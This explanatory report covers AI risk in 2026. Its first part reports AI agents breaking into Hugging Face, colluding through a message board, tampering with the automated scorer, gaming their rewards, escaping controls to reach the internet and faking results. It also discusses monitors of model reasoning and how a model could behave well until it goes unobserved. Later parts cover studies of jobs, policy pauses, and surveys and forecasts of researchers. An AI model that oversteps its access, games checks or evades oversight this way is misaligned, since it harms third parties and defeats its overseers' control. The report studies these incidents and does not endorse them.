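| OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | From 9 July | 21 July | 12 days |
| Anthropic | Three, unnamed | From April | 30 July | At least three months |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |

Meta's Muse also entered another company's systems during a test by the security firm Irregular, after what Meta called a misconfiguration. In September the research organisation Transluce reported that agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

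OpenAI disclosed its breach sooner than the others, but only after its victim had gone public. Anthropic's review is more encouraging in one way, because the company looked for incidents that nobody had reported. The review also shows why rare misbehaviour matters. If only three of the 141,000 runs were responsible, the rate was one in 47,000, and a developer doing 47,000 such runs a week would expect about one break-in a week.

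The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face breach was therefore not an isolated case. The count can't show whether agents are misbehaving more often per task, because developers are running far more agents than before and looking harder for misbehaviour.

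### Loss of control or poor testing

Records published in August make it hard to defend the early, reassuring claim that the agents did not know they were hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help everyone's cheating, and because they were inclined to help other agents. One agent objected to running unauthorised code on a real company's system, paused, and then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents hadn't known they were hacking and were just completing a task, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, had said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

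A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity clearly unethical and left, and says that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board soon took part. Participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never found the board, so their absence is little evidence of restraint.

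Other critics blame people more than machines. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs OpenAI missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns on the issue of nonprofit control of OpenAI, notes that employees decided how to test the model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial repair.

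OpenAI's own findings give this a good deal of support. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but had not switched it on for these tests. The current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software that ChatGPT places around the model made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The agents in July had neither protection, and OpenAI had told them to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

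Better security would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but weak security doesn't explain why they tried to get there. OpenAI attributes that partly to training. Agents that probed their surroundings for answers sometimes earned higher rewards, which strengthened the habit. Earlier writers had warned about this problem, known as specification gaming. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and the evidence favours that over either explanation alone.

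The behaviour also fits part of the argument from instrumental convergence. Nobody told the agents to acquire credentials, recruit helpers or tamper with records of their own actions, but they did all three because this was useful for passing the test. Self-preservation was less evident, and some agents deliberately ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. That is compatible with the theory, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on some tasks and they carried the habit too far. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose.

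*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another of its internal models got around them and reached the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the model consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run. The consequences were much milder than those of the earlier breach, but the tendency behind it had evidently survived the tighter controls, so missing safeguards were probably not the only cause.

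Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the July breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that agents become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned. Developers are now training against this behaviour, but a few months of incidents provide too little evidence to tell whether the training will remove it or only teach models to avoid the versions that monitors recognise.

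The incidents are also a poor guide to far more capable systems because these agents made little effort to hide from people. They aimed their tampering at the automated scorer and wrote down their plans in reasoning that investigators could read afterwards. A system that understood its overseers better might behave well until it could act without being caught, so a year without incidents would be less reassuring with that system than with these agents. The investigators also could not read all the records themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

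Nothing in 2026 came close to causing the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's chain of premises, but the July breach looks like one of the smaller failures he expected first. OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot".

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of AI's effect on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, which handles the payrolls of millions of Americans, to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with those in which it can do little. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell behind. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. An August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent but found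 no widespread displacement.

The 19 per cent gap in young workers' employment is relative, so it could arise without anyone being dismissed. It would be the same if their employment in exposed occupations had stayed at 100 while comparable employment elsewhere grew from 100 to 123. The age pattern is still striking, because a general slump in programming should hurt older programmers too. It fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners learned at university more easily than what older workers learned on the job.

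Remote work is another possible explanation for reduced hiring of juniors in jobs exposed to AI. Most of these are desk jobs, many of which people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train from a distance. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large American company who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22 per cent more comments on their code than those with a distant teammate. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed during the pandemic. A firm whose senior staff work from home might therefore hire fewer juniors even without AI.

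Remote work could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Stanford team found a similar pattern after excluding occupations that people can do remotely. Remote work spread in 2020, well before the gap opened, but that doesn't rule it out as a cause, because a hiring boom in 2021 could have hidden its effect on beginners. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which made technology firms more cautious about hiring just as ChatGPT arrived.

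Unemployment figures have shown much less. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues with the Budget Lab at Yale, found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from occupations exposed to AI. It also compared the jobs of recent graduates with those of slightly older ones and found little sign of a sudden change after ChatGPT's release. The data end in 2025, before the most capable agents were released.

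These results can all be true. A firm that stops recruiting junior programmers dismisses nobody, and a graduate who becomes a teacher or goes back to university instead does not count as unemployed. Some graduates would then have worse jobs and lower pay, without a spike in unemployment. There would be further harm later if firms that no longer train beginners run short of experienced staff. So far the evidence suggests a real difficulty for one group of workers, much smaller and slower than the mass breakdown that Toffler expected. It does not show what would happen if AI could do the senior jobs as well.

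### Pauses, warnings and a voluntary accord

After the breach, OpenAI paused the later, trial-and-error stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It now requires that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. If the monitor detects the problem, that would be a large improvement on the 68 days.

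Employees also began to speak out. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the danger of AI. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that researchers at the company had claimed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's employees have seen unreleased models and internal incidents, so their alarm deserves some weight. But the company attracts recruits who already worry about AI, so their opinions are not representative even of the industry.

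Amodei published his essay days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face breach and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent studying the current ones could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

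1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law forbids such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

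Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The first step is the easiest, because an evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot make it slow down.

Within weeks, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, following the September escape, and halted the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up a finished product over safety concerns.

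On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The government obtained these promises about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which is faster than legislation usually passes, but it did so by asking only for promises it could not enforce.

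### Laws and speed limits

European law is enforceable but took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators later added specific rules for general-purpose models. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers took effect 64 months after the proposal. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months, as in METR's original estimate, it grew more than 500-fold in that time.

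The Act can also miss dangers that arise before a model reaches the market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development at that stage. OpenAI's internal research model, which drove the Hugging Face breach, may therefore have fallen outside the definition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

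Amodei's proposals for American law, published on 30 November, would cover models that companies use internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model inside the company (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). A regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

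Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial relative to the pace of AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves Anthropic's best model able to complete tasks about a fifth shorter than it otherwise could. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, which may matter more than the delay.

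The most novel measure is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in Anthropic's research on more capable successors. If a new generation takes six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by only about 8 per cent. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, the wait would double it, and however fast research became, Anthropic could produce at most 26 generations a year. The rule does little now but would slow an intelligence explosion, as long as Anthropic kept to it when a rival did not.

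Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would "evolve", and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless someone other than the developer decides when a limit can change.

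Amodei hopes that Anthropic will lead a "race to the top", in which its careful practices attract recruits and customers, so rivals adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the broader objection that a leading company also pulls its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Others want development to stop altogether, which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable.

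Some governments oppose even a slowdown in AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down in September because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Each government fears that its own restraint would benefit the other. That makes the third step of Amodei's plan the hardest, and without it the first two steps apply to only one side of the race.

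Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised about $81 billion on 19 November. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later, too late to help the sale, and a delay is an expensive way to advertise. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, since it could meet strict rules more easily than a smaller competitor could.

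Not all the developers agree internally on what the extra time is for. Lotz cites reporting by Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei has disputed that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Gradual disempowerment would not require any machine to seize power, so a developer could honour all of these safeguards and still help bring it about.

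## What surveys of researchers found, and how wording changes the answers

The AI researchers who warned the public in September 2026 were a small group who had chosen to speak. Several research groups have surveyed others in the field, including people who would otherwise have kept quiet, about what they expect. The results are among the most quoted numbers in the debate over AI.

### When researchers expect machines to do every task

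Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals since 2016. It asks when there will be *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents a similar question about occupations. The table shows when respondents as a group gave each a 50% chance of having happened. The numbers of researchers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the HLMI dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

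| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 12 years in the next survey. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys. By December 2024 the expected wait had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18, although only eight years had passed. In principle, forecasters who expect to bring a date forward next year should bring it forward now. Two large revisions in the same direction may therefore mean that researchers were slow to take in the evidence, or that progress surprised them twice.

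AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026, but respondents had not seen the agents of 2025 and 2026 when they gave them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading developers are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The survey therefore leaves out many of the people who know the newest systems best, though they also have a financial interest in those systems.

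A date like 2042 depends partly on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. AI Impacts has usually averaged the probabilities. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so the group's date is 2047, although three of the five think HLMI will probably not arrive by then.

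AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an AI milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates.

### Every task or every occupation

The difference between the table's last two columns is much harder to explain. In the latest survey, the forecast for full automation of occupations is 2098, which is 56 years after the forecast for HLMI. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Slow adoption by employers doesn't account for the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do.

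AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so few respondents can have contradicted themselves, and the two groups should hold much the same views. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and then name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just imagined a machine performing an operation may notice obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. If so, the later date rests on more thought. But thinking about the hardest job could also make people too pessimistic about how soon machines could do the rest.

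Without a way to settle this, 2098 represents researchers' beliefs as well as 2042 does, though most headlines use the earlier date. AI Impacts conceded in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its main forecast was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Both dates have also moved earlier, so it is much clearer that researchers' forecasts are getting shorter than which date they believe.

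### The chance of extinction or something like it

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely they think progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and lasting way. In December 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, up from 5 per cent and 16.2 per cent a year earlier.

The mean is higher than the median because a few people give very high answers. If five researchers say 1, 5, 10, 20 and 55 per cent, the median is 10 and the mean about 18. The real answers are spread more widely. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 per cent ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

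A median can double in about a year even if hardly anyone changes their answer, because people favour round numbers and many choose either 5 or 10 per cent. If the share of respondents giving 10 per cent or more rises from just under half to just over half, the median can jump from 5 to 10. In 2023, that share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the version of the question. The mean, which rose by about two points, is the better guide to how much opinion changed.

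Different versions of the question produced differences as large as this apparent change. In 2023 one group estimated the chance that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and its median was 10 per cent. The group asked the general question, which covers every cause, had a median of 5 per cent. An outcome cannot be less probable from all causes than from one of them. The likely reason for the discrepancy, identified by Tversky and Kahneman, is that people find an event easier to believe when they are given a cause. AI Impacts draws a more favourable conclusion in its *FAQ* on the surveys, pointing out that thousands of researchers answered four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes and that the median was never below 5 per cent. That is good evidence that most respondents do not consider the risk negligible, but it is not good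 evidence that they can distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one.

In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists (about a third of all respondents) gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

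In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI's long-run effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected it to be good and 29.1 per cent bad. The sample is too small, and the question too different from those in earlier surveys, to show that optimism has fallen. In the same survey, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, so researchers who disagree about when it will arrive may also define it differently.

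Researchers with similar fears also favour different policies. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 what speed of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

### Percentages, odds and answers in people's own words

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the answer format changes the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Some participants answered with a percentage. Others gave odds, such as 1 in 10,000, and were shown the odds of other rare events as reference examples. The typical estimate was several orders of magnitude lower among those who gave odds. A drop of even three orders of magnitude would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20,000.

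One explanation is that percentages are a clumsy way to express very small chances. Somebody who thinks extinction is about as likely as a one-in-a-million accident has to write 0.0001 per cent, and most people will write 1 per cent instead, which is 10,000 times as much. But the examples may also have lowered the answers, because participants who see only extremely unlikely examples may assume that the researchers expect an extremely small number. The test shows that at least one format badly misrepresents what people think, but not which one. Perhaps people had no definite number in mind until they were asked.

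AI researchers use small probabilities at work and are probably less easily misled. But AI Impacts also asks for percentages, so it would be worth trying the odds format on its respondents before treating the difference between 5 and 10 per cent as important.

Asking about a danger by name also makes it more prominent. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. In AI Impacts' survey, where respondents rated a list of possible dangers, 46 per cent said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83 per cent said the same of false information such as deepfakes. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think a risk deserves substantial concern without considering it the main one.

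### An early survey and its four audiences

In 1973, the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine takeover of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

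The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly than AI Impacts later did, as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach this looser definition to the AI Impacts results, which makes the researchers' forecast seem to be about a much less capable machine.

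Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, who gave noticeably different answers:

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
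| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The group most interested in AGI was the most worried and the most likely to reply. Its members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Weighting each group's average by the number of people invited would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from 18 per cent to about 12. Even this assumes that the nine in ten Greek researchers who did not reply agreed with the one in ten who did.

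By coincidence, the overall mean of 18 per cent is almost the same as AI Impacts' mean for 2024. The most-cited authors, whose mean was 8 per cent, are a better comparison because AI Impacts also surveys people for their published research. Concern among such researchers has therefore probably grown over the twelve years between the surveys, but the size of the increase is uncertain because only 29 of the most-cited authors replied and the questions differed. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, which should raise the estimate. AI Impacts counts severe disempowerment as well as extinction, which should raise the AI Impacts estimate too.

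### Twenty-four risks over five years

A more recent study, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, covers a much shorter period and includes much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to question 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, from September to November 2025. In each round, experts gave ratings and reasons, then saw everyone else's without names and could revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, though they may still drift towards the majority. About four in five experts completed every round.

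The study divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

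On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. They then estimated the same risks assuming that organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The table gives the figures for some of the most serious risks. The first misalignment figure is calculated from the reported fall of eight percentage points.

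| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

These percentages are not comparable with AI Impacts' 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, because catastrophe here includes much smaller events. Hurricane Katrina, for example, cost enough to count. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because, by existing estimates, some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. They also acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe, since a permanent dictatorship might be as bad as a hundred million deaths rather than one million.

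The risks cannot simply be added together or reduced to one figure, either. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* said that the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing catastrophic harm. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5 per cent, and the chance of any catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of one kind. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they could only happen together, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI-designed virus could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

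Read literally, the second column suggests that modest efforts would nearly halve the worst risks. Experts may well believe that, but the study did not specify the efforts, and respondents probably imagined different policies. People who have just estimated a risk without safeguards will also feel some pressure to give a lower number with them. The size of the drop therefore indicates confidence that something can be done, but does not help a government choose what to do.

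### Polls of the public

The public sounds more alarmed than the researchers. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for *Politico*. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 55 and 65 per cent said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a substantial or moderate risk of doing so.

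None of these words stands for a definite number. One person may call a 2 per cent risk of extinction moderate because the stakes are so high, and another may reserve the word for a 30 per cent risk. The total also mixes people with very different views. Across the six countries, an average of 12 per cent thought destruction almost certain, while 25.8 per cent called the risk moderate. Someone who called it moderate could easily agree with the median AI researcher.

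Questions about policy are just as sensitive to wording. In the Public First poll, between 45 and 51 per cent supported a pause in developing more powerful AI when the alternative was to continue for the sake of large benefits. A few days earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely American voters in a Data for Progress poll supported a bill to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The more drastic policy got more support, perhaps because respondents could reject the bill without endorsing its opposite. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its own September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

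Opinion on speed seems firmer. In a poll reported by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 8 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly, while 27 per cent thought the pace about right. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The public is therefore worried about both the pace of change and a possible conflict of interests. A majority can be right that its institutions are struggling to keep up, since people see that at work and at school, but they have no comparable experience of machines more capable than humans.

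In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discriminating against job applicants. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

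This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that one worry drives out another in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, which have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. To test whether one issue displaces another in this way, researchers would have to track budgets and timetables.

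### Who answers, and how well they forecast

When few people respond to a survey, estimates of what the whole group thinks depend heavily on assumptions about those who did not reply. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. If nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. It is probably much closer to half than to either extreme, since there is no reason for all the researchers who did not reply to think alike. In 2023 AI Impacts offered payment and revealed little about the questions in advance, which should have made the survey less likely to attract mainly people with strong views.

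People who choose a survey because of its subject can give very different answers from researchers in general. The organisers of a 2026 event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer before the event of between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the median among researchers in 2023. Changes to the wording and two more years of progress may explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it. The MIT study's sample falls between these two groups. Participants needed relevant experience or publications, but the study recruited partly through an open form and through participants' colleagues. People who work on AI risk are also likely to have chosen the work because they think the risk is serious.

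Even a perfectly representative survey would show only what researchers believe. They are trained to build AI systems, and they rarely get to learn from long-range forecasts that turned out wrong. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, so their own panel's figures may be too high. The risk of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond to a dangerous machine, and an expert in neural networks has no special knowledge of that.

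Researchers should do better on nearer and more technical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which researchers saw at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents can probably do both already. If so, researchers did not expect these abilities too soon, but this is only weak evidence about the accuracy of their estimates for outcomes that depend on a century of politics.

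Agreement among respondents is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same sources. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88 per cent of answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models had very probably been trained on published surveys and articles about AI risk, so counting them as 241 additional experts would mostly count the same human opinions again. Researchers read one another's estimates too, and if many of them adopted a figure from the same few writers, their agreement adds little evidence for it.

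## What forecasting tournaments and panels found

Participants in a forecasting tournament are rewarded for accuracy and asked for their reasons, whereas people who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong and seldom have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran such tournaments in the 2010s and used them to identify *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. He and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, have since tried to apply the method to the risk of human extinction.

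### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognized that forecasting tournaments would be a poor fit for extreme risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they pointed out that forecasters of such risks learn very slowly whether they were right, and that it is hard to find near-term events that are good proxies for outcomes decades away.

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that events would settle within a few years. On distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, and they gave prizes for persuasive explanations. This gave participants a reason to take one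 another's arguments seriously, but also to aim for the consensus, which may be wrong.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another team's summary of the arguments and could revise its forecasts.

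At the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 per cent among experts and 2.1 per cent among superforecasters.

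The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that experts and superforecasters were closer on the total risk from all causes. Experts as a whole put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, against 9 and 1 per cent for superforecasters. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was therefore about twice the superforecasters', while the AI specialists among them gave an estimate for extinction from AI that was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

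Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge. The groups still disagreed after months of debate, in which they exchanged millions of words, according to Karger (2023) in *Forecasting existential risks*.

Rational people who start from the same assumptions and share all their evidence should end up agreeing. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the continued disagreement less puzzling if participants mostly looked for evidence that supported their existing views. People can do that more comfortably when no outcome will embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, which fits this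 explanation.

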